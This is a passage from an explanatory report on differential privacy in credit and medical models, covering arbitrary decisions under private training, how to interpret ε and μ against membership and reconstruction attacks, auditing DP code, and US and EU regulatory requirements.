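Pena concludes that DP would not significantly affect most consumers but could affect those close to being refused. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, and the noise moves predictions by up to two percentage points. Applicants at 3% or 30% get the same decision with or without the noise, but an applicant at 9% could be refused because of it. Most of the harm therefore falls on people near the cut-off, even if every group's predictions get worse by the same amount. Pena interviewed seven people from the credit industry, who generally expected this too. One added that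 an individual applicant would never know they had been affected.

Twenty consumers, in five groups, played a board game in which each player looked after an invented applicant, such as Rosie, a retired nurse with an income of £9,984, or Adam, a data scientist who earned £65,000. Dice rolls changed the applicants' risk scores, which determined the credit products they could have. Adam nearly always kept his good credit cards, while Rosie sometimes lost all access to credit.

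Several players, though not all, thought a worse score would harm them more than a leak of their financial data. If the errors had to be unequal, most wanted the larger ones to fall on well-off applicants, who would still get decent credit. Others wanted the same rules for everybody. Many objected to the randomness itself because they thought lending decisions should rest on facts. One player said the randomness would mean "getting an unfair judgment".

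The game presented DP as protection against a data leak, but private training does not protect borrowers if someone steals the lender's files. The game also rolled the dice for each applicant, whereas DP-SGD adds noise only during training. One group worried that refused applicants would keep reapplying in the hope of a luckier roll. Reapplying would not help with a privately trained model, because the same details get the same score until the lender retrains. The players' complaint about chance still applies, since chance affects which model the lender ends up with.

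### Same records, different decision

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured how much that chance matters. For each of several values of ε, they trained 5,000 private logistic regressions on the same records. The models differed only in their random noise. If a share $p$ of the models say yes to a person, the disagreement about that person is

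$$\mu = 4p(1-p)$$

This is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly, in which case the decision is a coin flip. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, so without DP there would be no disagreement. At ε = 1, the results on four small public datasets were:

| Prediction | Training records | AUC | Average disagreement | Disagreement for the most affected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
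| Credit card approved | 489 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Type of contraception | 1,104 | 0.63 | 0.73 | at least 0.995 |
| Type of skin disease | 268 | 0.70 | 0.89 | at least 0.99 |
| Breast tumour malignant | 622 | 0.80 | 0.44 | at least 0.99 |

The breast-tumour result is more worrying than the credit result, because the tumour model ranks patients fairly well but still classifies some of them almost at random. At ε = 2.5, about 84% of the models correctly classified a 56-year-old patient's tumour as malignant, but at ε = 0.5 only 58% did. The credit result looks worse, but no lender would use a model with an AUC of 0.55.

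For output perturbation, which adds noise only to the finished weights, Kulynych and colleagues worked out the exact share of models that say yes:

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot x}{\|x\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list of facts about the person, θ holds the weights before noise is added, and σ is the size of the noise. The numerator is the person's distance from the cut-off, and the denominator is the typical effect of the noise on their score. An applicant who is above the cut-off by three times the typical effect is approved by 99.9% of the models, compared with 69% for an applicant above it by half the typical effect. This agrees with Pena's conclusion that people near the cut-off have the most to lose.

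By the same formula, the noise that output perturbation needs is inversely proportional to the number of records if the penalty on large weights stays the same. If a lender had ten times as many borrowers, the applicant at half the typical effect would be at five times the typical effect, and practically every model would agree on that applicant. Results from the 489 credit applications are therefore a poor guide to results at a national bank.

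Some arbitrariness may remain even with a lot of data. On the study's largest dataset, which had 50,000 training photographs, disagreement at ε ≈ 2.2 averaged only 0.11 but was at least 0.81 for the most affected 5% of photographs. Better accuracy does not necessarily remove the arbitrariness either. On an artificial dataset, models could be within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy and still have a disagreement of 0.8 for some people.

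Chance also affects models without DP. Neural networks start from random weights, and a lender that happened to have different past borrowers would get a different model. Kulynych and colleagues left out both effects to measure the randomness that DP adds.

### Explaining a refusal

Lenders often have a legal duty to give reasons for refusing credit. A private model is fixed once training ends, so staff can truthfully say that a high balance and two missed payments pushed an applicant over the cutoff. But they may not be able to say that the records justify where the cutoff lies, because another training run on the same borrowers, with the same ε and similar accuracy, might have approved the application. Kulynych and colleagues argue that such a decision can't be justified, because it depends on random numbers and not on anything about the applicant.

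One argument for the randomness is that it could give people a second chance, because lenders with different noise would refuse different people, whereas a model shared by every lender would refuse the same people everywhere. Kulynych and colleagues accept that this may have some force in lending, but not in medicine, where patients need a consistent diagnosis. They reject another defence, that a lottery at least treats similar people alike, because a fair lottery draws again for each person, while private training draws only once. Anyone disadvantaged by that draw stays disadvantaged until the next model.

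They recommend that institutions measure disagreement before using a private model. The test uses the private records, so publishing the disagreement scores, or declining to predict when disagreement is high, can reveal something about the training data and break the privacy guarantee. How to do this privately was still an open problem when they wrote.

With output perturbation, a lender can partly address these errors by having a person review applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off, say within twice the typical effect of the noise. The lender can estimate that effect because the amount of noise is not secret and it already has the private weights. This check uses no extra privacy budget because it does not use the training records again. It would not work as simply for DP-SGD, where the noise from early steps affects all the later ones.

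### Exposed without DP, misjudged with it

The groups that benefit most from the privacy DP provides may also be harmed most by the accuracy it loses. An ordinary model may memorise the record of a patient with a rare condition, which exposes that patient to an attack. A model trained with DP may fail to learn the condition, which leads to worse predictions for later patients with that condition.

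Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving unusual patients less privacy so that the model learns more from them. They point out that Black mothers in the United States die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers and already have reason to distrust hospitals. They think it would be unethical to make such patients choose between a prediction that might reveal a past abortion and one that is less accurate.

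The evidence that the same groups face both greater privacy risk and greater accuracy loss under DP comes mostly from separate experiments. Knolle and colleagues found in their audit that some minority groups were over-represented among the most exposed patients, while in the digit experiment a small group lost the most accuracy under DP. Combining these results assumes that the same kinds of records are affected in both cases. This is plausible because an unusual record has a large gradient, so it strongly influences a model trained without DP and loses the most to clipping. However, the results for under-30s in the X-ray study show that a small group is not necessarily hard to classify.

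Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, came closer to a direct test by measuring unfairness and exposure in the same kind of model. They trained small models to read chest X-rays, building them on top of networks already pretrained on images. For each setup they followed the audit design of Knolle and colleagues, with 200 models and 10,500 patients. They also measured how often the models called sick patients healthy in different demographic groups.

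Exposure to the attack and unequal rates of missed disease were largely separate problems. Patients whose sex, race or age showed clearly in the models' data were about as exposed as other patients. When the researchers removed this demographic information, the differences between age groups in missed disease shrank, but the attack worked just as well. Exposure depended on how unusual the patient was, the size of the small model and how long it trained.

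This weakens the idea that one change could fix both unfairness and leakage, but it doesn't settle the double bind, because none of these models used DP. A full test would score each patient's exposure in ordinary models, train private models on the same patients, and check whether predictions worsen most for new patients who resemble the most exposed ones. Askari and Golnari knew of no earlier study that had measured demographic information, diagnostic gaps and exposure on the same models, even without DP.

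Their results do suggest that some hospitals can avoid much of the dilemma. With one of the pretrained networks, 59.6% of patients had an attack AUC of at least 0.9 when the model on top was a small neural network. With a simple linear model on top, 1.4% did, which is still about 150 of 10,500 patients. The linear model was also slightly better at diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.772 against 0.766.

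## How strong the guarantee has to be

Mohammadi and colleagues found that medical models usually stay accurate enough for clinical use at ε of about 10 but often lose a lot of accuracy at ε of about 1. Lenders with few borrowers face the same choice between accuracy and a stronger guarantee. Much of the debate over the accuracy lost to differential privacy (DP) is therefore about whether ε = 10 protects anyone.

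### From ε to an attacker's certainty

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Maria's record was in the training data, and puts the probability at $p$ before seeing the model. The odds are then $p$ to 1 − $p$. Under DP, any result is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with her record as without it, so the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Converted back to a probability $q$, and ignoring δ, the limit is

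$$q \le \frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{p\,e^{\varepsilon} + 1 - p}$$

| ε | Attacker starts at 50% | Attacker starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

The last column might describe an insurer that knows only that Maria lives near the hospital. At ε = 3, if the insurer guessed that she was a patient there, it would still probably be wrong. At ε = 8 it could be almost certain that she was, so by this calculation a model with ε = 8 is hardly private.

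### A measure that fits the noise better

The limits in that table are correct but often far too pessimistic for models trained with DP-SGD. A pair of values for ε and δ is one point on a curve, since the same training run also satisfies DP with a larger ε and a smaller δ. A limit calculated from only one point has to assume the worst case for the rest of the curve.

Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, propose reporting a different number, μ. A training procedure has a guarantee of μ if telling whether Maria's record was in the data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. When μ = 0, the two curves are identical and nobody can do better than guess.

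This gives a simple limit on the AUC of any membership inference attack, which Alrawajfeh and colleagues use for their tabular model PrivTab:

$$\text{AUC} \le \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

It is the formula that Knolle and colleagues used to score patients, with the two curves μ apart. The limit is 0.61 at μ = 0.4 and 0.87 at μ = 1.6. At even odds, the attacker's best possible accuracy is Φ(μ/2). The table applies this to Gomez and colleagues' conversions from ε, at δ = 0.00001:

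| ε | μ | Best accuracy, knowing only ε | Best accuracy, knowing μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98% | 68% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.995% | 84% |

Gomez and colleagues work through an image model that other researchers had trained with ε = 8. Judged by ε and δ alone, an attacker who wrongly accuses 10% of outsiders might identify 99.95% of the members. The full calculation allows at most 61%. (One table in the paper gives this model a μ of 1.3 instead of the 1.57 in the text, which would lower the limit to about 51%.)

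The better figures apply only where μ describes the noise well. Gomez and colleagues' rule of thumb is that it does for DP-SGD with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. It describes the noise poorly when a borrower reports her own default status and lies 27% of the time. Her ε is 1, and an observer who starts at even odds can actually be right 73% of the time. The same ε therefore protects her much less than it protects a borrower in a model trained with DP-SGD.

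An average accuracy of 84% also doesn't show how well an attacker can do by accusing only people they are nearly sure are members. At μ = 2, such an attacker could identify 4.3% of members while wrongly accusing 1 outsider in 10,000. If 1% of the candidates are members, about 81% of the accusations would be correct. At μ = 0.5, the same attacker could identify only 0.06% of members, and about 6% of the accusations would be correct. So ε = 10 still allows a few people to be badly exposed, which ε = 2 mostly prevents.

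The limits also cover attackers who try to guess a missing fact in someone's record. If an attacker would guess it correctly 25% of the time without the model, the model can raise that to at most 43% at μ = 0.5 and 91% at μ = 2. The 25% has to include whatever the attacker could infer from other people's records, because DP doesn't limit those inferences.

### The case for ε near 1

In their draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais report a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most real situations. They say many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end have not always found meaningful privacy. They leave open which value is right. When the agency published the final version in March 2025, Gary Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

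A practical reason to start low is that institutions retrain their models. Alrawajfeh and colleagues give the rule for combining several analyses of the same records:

$$\mu_{\text{total}}^2 = \mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \dots$$

A privacy budget that looks tolerable for one model can give almost no protection over a series of them. Suppose a lender retrains every year for ten years and Ben's record stays in the data throughout. If each model has ε = 8, the total μ is 1.67 × √10, or about 5.3, and an attacker who collects all ten models could be right 99.6% of the time. If each has ε = 1, the total μ is 0.85 and the attacker's best accuracy is 67%.

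### The case for a very large budget

Other researchers think the membership attacker is the wrong one to plan for. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues argued in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024) that patients care much more about someone rebuilding their scans from a model. They say an attacker who already holds a patient's scan has little reason to attack the model.

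The researchers trained networks on three sets of medical images, without pretraining, and compared three attackers. The worst-case attacker knows the target image in advance. A slightly weaker one doesn't know the image but has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails. They calculated theoretical limits for these two and ran a real attack for the third.

In the real attack, hospitals train a shared model by federated learning through a malicious central server. The server adds a layer in front of the network and sets each hospital's batch size to one image. For each unit in that layer, the gradient for the weights is the image multiplied by a single number, and the gradient for the unit's constant term is that same number. Dividing the first gradient by the second recovers the image exactly.

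The results below are for 10,015 skin photographs, from which the model had to predict which patients needed immediate treatment. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well predictions match the truth, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The other columns give the share of images that each attacker could rebuild.

| ε | MCC | Worst case | Slightly weaker | Real attack |
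|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.37 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No DP | 0.52 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ε = 1 billion the model was as accurate as one trained without DP, and the attack still failed. The contrast was sharper for outlining liver tumours. The model's overlap with the true outline, where 1 is perfect, was 0.06 at ε = 20, 0.30 at ε = 1 billion and 0.28 without DP. A hospital with such data can't train a useful model at any conventional privacy budget. On the largest dataset, of radiology images, the model was slightly less accurate even at ε = 1 trillion, with an MCC of 0.71 against 0.72 without DP.

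At ε = 1 billion, the noise in the skin attack had σ = 0.02, which is enough to stop reconstruction but does nothing against membership inference. Suppose the clipped gradient has length $C$, spread evenly over a million weights. Each weight then carries about 0.001$C$ of signal under noise of 0.02$C$, so the server can't read the pixels. But someone who already has the image can compute its gradient and compare it with the noisy one across all million weights at once. Along the direction of the image's gradient, the signal is $C$ and the noise is still 0.02$C$, which leaves no doubt that the image was there.

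The same arithmetic shows why lenders should not rely on this result. If a record has 20 columns and the model has 20 weights, each column contributes about 0.22$C$. Noise of 0.02$C$ would change each value by roughly 9%, so the server would recover most of the application. Ziller and colleagues mention earlier work on a different attacker, which found that an ε roughly equal to the number of values in a record was enough to prevent reconstruction. That ε is very large for a photograph but might be 20 for a loan application.

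No theorem rules out a better attack at ε = 1 billion, and Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their results as permission to use any budget. They advise hospitals that would otherwise use no DP to use it with a very large budget. The attack is also extreme. A hospital could detect the malicious server with a simple check, and at the real batch size of 3,328 the attack rebuilt fewer than 5% of the radiology images even without DP. Access controls might have provided much of the same protection.

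The dismissal of membership inference is harder to accept. Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert worked on both this study and the 2026 audit, which gives an immunotherapy example where an attacker needs only a routine blood test to gain from knowing who was in the data. Ziller and colleagues do accept that strict budgets still matter where membership needs protection. A very large ε may be a sensible minimum for scans from a general hospital population, but it does not protect people in a dataset where everyone has the same diagnosis or has defaulted.

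### Choosing the noise from the risk

An institution can choose the attack risk it will accept and calculate the noise from that, instead of choosing ε first and then working out what an attacker could do. Kulynych (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, finds that choosing ε first adds more noise than necessary, and that calculating the noise directly from the attack risk makes models substantially more accurate at the same level of risk.

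Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker starting at even odds should be right no more than 60% of the time. If it uses ε to set this limit, the first formula in this section gives ε = 0.41. If it uses μ, it gets μ = 0.51, which corresponds to an ε of about 2. For one noisy result released with δ = 0.00001, using ε requires about four times as much noise as using μ.

This resolves only part of the dispute. Much of the objection to budgets between 2 and 10 comes from reading ε too pessimistically, and hospitals could use less noise there without giving up the protection they wanted. But no recalculation makes ε = 1 billion a useful guarantee against a membership attack. The hospital also has to choose which risk to limit. A limit on an attack's average accuracy does little to constrain an attacker who accuses only a few people, so Kulynych also sets the noise by limiting the share of members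 an attack can find at a given rate of false accusations.

### What a stated ε can leave out

Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the privacy unit at the top. Below them are the algorithm's correctness, its accuracy and bias, and then security, access control and how the institution collects data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so ε means little if a lower layer fails. Near and Darais describe the draft guidelines as a first step towards standards and hope experts will eventually certify differentially private systems for buyers who can't check the mathematics. The final guidelines keep the pyramid and a list of "privacy hazards".

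Even two accurately reported values of ε may not be comparable if they use different values of δ. By Gomez and colleagues' conversions, a Gaussian method with ε = 8 at δ = $10^{-9}$ has a μ of 1.26, while one with ε = 6 at δ = $10^{-5}$ has a μ of 1.31. The first is more private despite its larger ε, because its μ is lower. Near and Darais give an example in which an analyst could truthfully describe the same noise as ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39, depending on the choice of δ. They recommend converting at δ = $10^{-5}$ and publishing the original parameters so that others can redo the calculation.

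The privacy unit causes larger errors, and Near and Darais consider it more important than ε in many ways. Their example is a customer who buys 610 of the 632 spiced lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. A guarantee that covers single purchases hides whether she bought one more, but not whether she bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. In a loan table with one row per monthly payment, a guarantee that covers single rows would hide one late payment but give little protection to a borrower who was late for two years.

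To check for this, Near and Darais suggest writing down the two possibilities an attacker would want to tell apart, and asking whether the corresponding datasets differ by only one unit. If they don't, the stated ε does not apply to that harm. An institution can fix the problem by keeping at most $k$ rows per person and adding noise in proportion to $k$. A monthly limit is weaker, because it doesn't protect habits that continue from month to month. Ziller and colleagues could not apply such a limit to their radiology images, because the dataset doesn't show which images came from the same patient.

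A method that lets each person choose their own ε has a subtler flaw. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) studied training that draws records less often from people who choose a smaller ε. To keep the batch size constant, the program must draw everyone else's records more often, and it adjusts the noise to suit. Each person still gets the ε they asked for, but the rest of their privacy curve changes with other people's choices. A group of participants can exploit this by choosing ε values that expose someone else. The attacks succeeded against 62% of the targeted people without breaking anyone's stated guarantee.

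The reported ε is too small if it leaves out tuning runs. Suppose a lender tries 20 learning rates, each in a run with μ = 0.4, and reports the privacy loss of only the last run. The total μ is 0.4 × √20, or about 1.8, so the limit on the attack AUC is 0.90 rather than 0.61. This total covers the release of all 20 models. Releasing only the best one may leak less, but the lender would need a separate proof of that.

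Counting the tuning toward the privacy budget can add fairly little noise to the final run. For the private models they compared with PrivTab, Alrawajfeh and colleagues set aside half of μ for choosing the learning rate. Because the squares of the μ values add up to the square of the total, 87% of μ was left for the final run, which needs only about 15% more noise than it would with the full budget. The trial runs share the half set aside, so they are much noisier, and the lender may pick a worse learning rate.

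Limits taken from the data can break the guarantee completely. Suppose a lender scales incomes by the highest income in its records and publishes that figure with the model. If one borrower earns $5 million and nobody else earns more than $200,000, the published figure reveals whether that borrower is in the data, so the guarantee fails for every finite ε. The survival study by Fukuyama and colleagues has this flaw, as they acknowledge. Developers can avoid it by choosing the limits from public knowledge, as Alrawajfeh and colleagues did, or by using part of the privacy budget to estimate them.

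Code can also be wrong even when the mathematics is right. If a programmer mistakenly divides the DP-SGD noise by a batch size of 200 twice instead of once, the noise is 200 times too small. The accounting software uses the σ that the programmer typed in, so it still reports the same ε, and the only visible symptom is that the model is surprisingly accurate.

An audit can catch such mistakes. The auditor trains many models with and without a chosen record and attacks them. A stated μ of 0.4 limits the attack's AUC to 0.61, so if the attack reliably reaches 0.75, the code or the accounting must be wrong. As with any attack test, a lower score proves much less. Near and Darais compare writing DP code to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and strongly recommend well-tested libraries. But the audits that Alrawajfeh and colleagues cite as evidence of faulty software include a 2026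 audit of the libraries themselves.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues verified the main steps of PrivTab's privacy proof with the proof checker Lean and tested that the program processes each person's row separately before adding noise. They also searched for pairs of tables that differed in one row and gave the most different summaries, and found that the noisy results were about as hard to tell apart as the theory predicts. The Lean proof covers the mathematics but not the running program, so a bug could still make the program behave differently from the mathematics.

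## What regulators require and how practitioners choose

No major US or EU law on health records, lending or AI requires differential privacy (DP) or sets a value of ε. Lawmakers set goals, such as a "very small" risk of identification or an accurate explanation of a credit refusal, and institutions choose how to meet them. DP makes some of these goals easier to meet and others harder.

### Patient records in the United States

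The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what US hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with identifiable health records. Its Privacy Rule offers two ways to de-identify records, after which the limits no longer apply.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives a hospital two ways to de-identify patient data. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified person analyses the data, concludes that an expected recipient would have only a very small chance of identifying anyone in it, and documents the reasoning. The US health department has never set a numerical threshold for "very small".

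Both routes suit tables of records better than trained models. A hospital can strip the 18 identifiers before training, but this does little to prevent membership inference, which does not rely on them. If a hospital's own audit had identified highly exposed patients, it might also struggle to say that it had no actual knowledge of a risk, though it is unclear whether the rule covers this case.

HIPAA's Expert Determination method fits differential privacy better than Safe Harbor does, because the expert has to judge whether a recipient could work out that a particular person is in the data. At ε = 1, if an insurer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria is in the data, seeing the model's output cannot raise that estimate above 2.7%, whatever else the insurer knows. The expert still has to decide whether 2.7% is small enough, but can defend the figure. Because the rule concerns expected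 recipients, the expert can also take access limits into account.

A hospital that uses a model only to treat its own patients needs neither route, because HIPAA lets it use identifiable records for treatment and for running the hospital. The problem arises when it wants to publish, sell or share the model.

### Refusals and model checks at US lenders

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) governs credit reports. Both laws apply to machine-learning models, as the research organisation FinRegLab explains in a summary of its 2026 report for banks, *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting*. A lender that refuses an applicant or charges them more must state the main reasons specifically and accurately.

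When a model is trained with DP-SGD, staff can still work out which facts lowered a score. But a credit bureau that deliberately added noise to applicants' own records in the reports it sold would have trouble complying with the FCRA, which requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. The noisy phone records in Kohli and Blumenstock's Nigerian simulation would probably raise the same problem if an American bureau supplied them.

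Banks also check their models under guidance from federal supervisors, who replaced the 2011 version on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. It also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) applies it to every institution the FDIC supervises, including smaller banks.

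The OCC's bulletin does not address DP. Its definition of a model clearly covers a logistic regression that predicts default, with or without added noise. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but it probably covers a tabular foundation model such as PrivTab, which only predicts a category.

### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It does not restrict who may have a copy of a trained model if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the model itself is personal data, and everyone who uses it needs a legal basis.

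The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, holds that trained models are not always anonymous. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone using means they are reasonably likely to use could extract a training subject's personal data from it or obtain that data by querying it.

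This has to hold for every person in the training data, so a low average attack score is not enough to show it. A few patients as exposed as those Knolle and colleagues found could make the whole model personal data.

The regulators name differential privacy once, as an example of a technique that may reduce identifiability, and they treat no single technique as decisive. They allow for less demanding tests when only employees can access the model than when anyone can download it. Passing an attack test counts only as evidence that the model resists that attack. An institution that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

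In September 2025, the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The EDPB then applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), issued for consultation. Under the draft's three tests, anonymous data should not make it possible to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. The inference test matters most for models, which rarely contain whole records.

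A footnote in the draft closely resembles the definition of DP. The regulators imagine anonymising a dataset twice, once with John Smith's data and once without. If an inference about John works equally well both times, it comes from the population rather than his record. In their example, a bank finds that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this finding to a new applicant who was never in the data. The inference may hurt the applicant, but it does not make the old loan records personal data. The ten specialists who defended the US census used the same reasoning about smoking and cancer.

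DP limits how much the two versions can differ, so it is natural evidence for this test. But the footnote sets no limit, and an institution would have to persuade a regulator that its ε was small enough. The privacy unit must also be the person, because the draft defines a record as all the data known to relate to one person, even if it fills several rows. A guarantee for single hospital stays or monthly payments would not be enough.

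Other parts of the draft bear on the dispute between DP's advocates and its critics:

| Argument | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Attackers have little reason to bother | Regulators warn against relying on a lack of motive, because motives change and are hard to prove |
| The partner has promised not to try | A contract can support technical measures but does not count as a legal prohibition |
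| Attacks take too much work | Most known techniques need limited resources, and AI agents will probably make them cheaper |
| Most accusations would be wrong | An attack fails if the attacker cannot tell which of the guesses is right |

The last row supports Jebreel and colleagues, who insisted that an attack's accusations should be reliable. But the regulators also count an attack as successful if the attacker can be confident about just one person, and the likelihood-ratio attack sometimes meets this standard.

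The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on amending it, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data. They will now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing test applies until they finish.

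### The AI Act and the European Health Data Space

The EU's AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with most AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their training data, reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and guard against attacks, including attacks on confidentiality, but the Act does not set an ε for that last requirement.

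These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from a main date of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Credit scoring is in the first group (Secure Privacy, 2026), and medical devices are in the second.

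Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a model that a private lender is already using when the high-risk rules start to apply becomes subject to them only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities have a separate deadline. Switching a model to differentially private training might count as a significant change, in which case improving borrowers' privacy would make the lender subject to the rules sooner.

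The rules for medical AI are less settled. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where product-safety law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 it also proposed changing how the Act lists the medical-device rules, as part of a wider reform of those rules (European Commission, 2025). Hospitals and their suppliers therefore do not yet know the full list of duties, though they know the date.

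The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will let researchers and companies apply to use health records held across the EU. Most of the rules on this reuse apply from March 2029. Applicants will need a permit and must work inside a secure computing environment, from which only non-personal data may leave. Permitted purposes include training algorithms, but a developer who trains a mortality model there will be able to take the weights out only if the model is anonymous. The regulation sets no ε, but a DP guarantee would be some of the clearer evidence a developer could give the body that checks what leaves. The regulation also bans using the data to refuse people credit or insurance.

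### Where the duties pull apart

Data minimisation, the GDPR principle that institutions should use no more personal data than they need, is in tension with differential privacy, which reduces accuracy less when there are more records. A lender that discarded most of its old records to comply would have to accept worse predictions or a weaker privacy guarantee.

Data minimisation can also favour DP. Under the EDPB's opinion, an institution that relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis must consider whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. A regulator could argue that a lender with 30,000 clients does not need an ordinary logistic regression, since PrivTab ranked that many credit-card clients equally well at a strict ε. A hospital with 59 patients could answer that no private model predicts nearly as well as an ordinary one.

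Explanations can leak training data. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people subject to automated scoring can ask how the system used their data to reach the result. Lenders may answer with counterfactual explanations, but one method tested by Babaei and colleagues produced these by disclosing real customers' details. Differentially private (DP) training would not prevent that, because the method goes back to the raw records. The DP guarantee covers a lender's explanations only if the lender generates them from the DP model alone.

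Bias testing requires information that privacy rules discourage institutions from holding. An institution cannot check whether private training hurts a small ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Saleh points out in *Navigating Privacy-Fairness Tradeoffs in AI-Driven Underwriting* that US lenders may not use race in their models but need it to compare approval rates, and that the law makes some allowance for such self-tests.

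The amended AI Act's new Article 4a lets institutions use especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The institution must restrict access to the data, must not share them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must also use "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures", of which the article names only pseudonymisation. The deletion rule fits badly with yearly retraining, because each new private model has new noise and may perform badly for a different group. Lenders can test for differences by sex or age under the ordinary rules, because neither is in this sensitive category.

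Reproducing a model exactly also conflicts with protecting privacy. A bank's validators like to rerun the training and get the same model. With DP-SGD, that requires the seed that generated the noise, and anyone with the seed and the training code could recompute the noise and remove it. The bank can let validators rerun the code with fresh noise and compare performance, but it should destroy the original seed or guard it as closely as the training records.

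### What a data-access rule did to borrowers

Lenders sometimes argue that privacy rules shut people out of credit. The best recent evidence is a 2026 working paper by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, summarised in the UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*. The working paper studies a rule about which data a lender may collect, not differential privacy.

Before 2019, Indian lending apps usually required borrowers to share their contacts, call logs and information about their text messages. Lenders used this data to judge risk and, when borrowers fell behind, to pressure them by contacting their friends and colleagues. In 2019 Google banned Android apps from collecting such data for lending. The rule did not cover iPhones, so Agarwal and colleagues used iPhone owners as a comparison group in a study of more than 200,000 applications to one large lender between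 2017 and 2022.

Applications from Android users rose by about 26%, but the lender's approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. If the lender had approved half its applicants before the rule, it would have made about 42 loans afterwards for every 50 before. Default rates on approved loans barely changed, and profit fell by 20–23%. Young, poor and first-time borrowers, and those from marginalised communities, were the most likely to lose access. This loss can have lasting effects, because a first loan from such a lender raised the chance of getting any formal credit within four years by 13.7 percentage points.

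Agarwal and colleagues estimate that borrowers valued the extra privacy at 21–36% of a month's income, which more than made up for the lost loans and raised consumer welfare by a net 0.2–0.6%. This is an average, and a borrower whom the lender permanently turned away may not have benefited.

The study provides little evidence of what lenders would lose by training models privately. The Google rule removed both information about each applicant and a way to collect debts, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. DP-SGD removes neither, so the noise that Kohli and Blumenstock added to applicants' phone records is a closer comparison.

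### The order of choices

In one hypothetical case, a regional lender has 30,000 past borrowers, of whom 2,400 defaulted, and wants to share its default model with a car-finance company. In another, a network of six hospitals has records of 90,000 admissions by 50,000 patients, with 1,800 deaths, and wants to give its mortality model to 40 outside clinics. The order in which they make their choices matters because some early choices can make later ones unnecessary.

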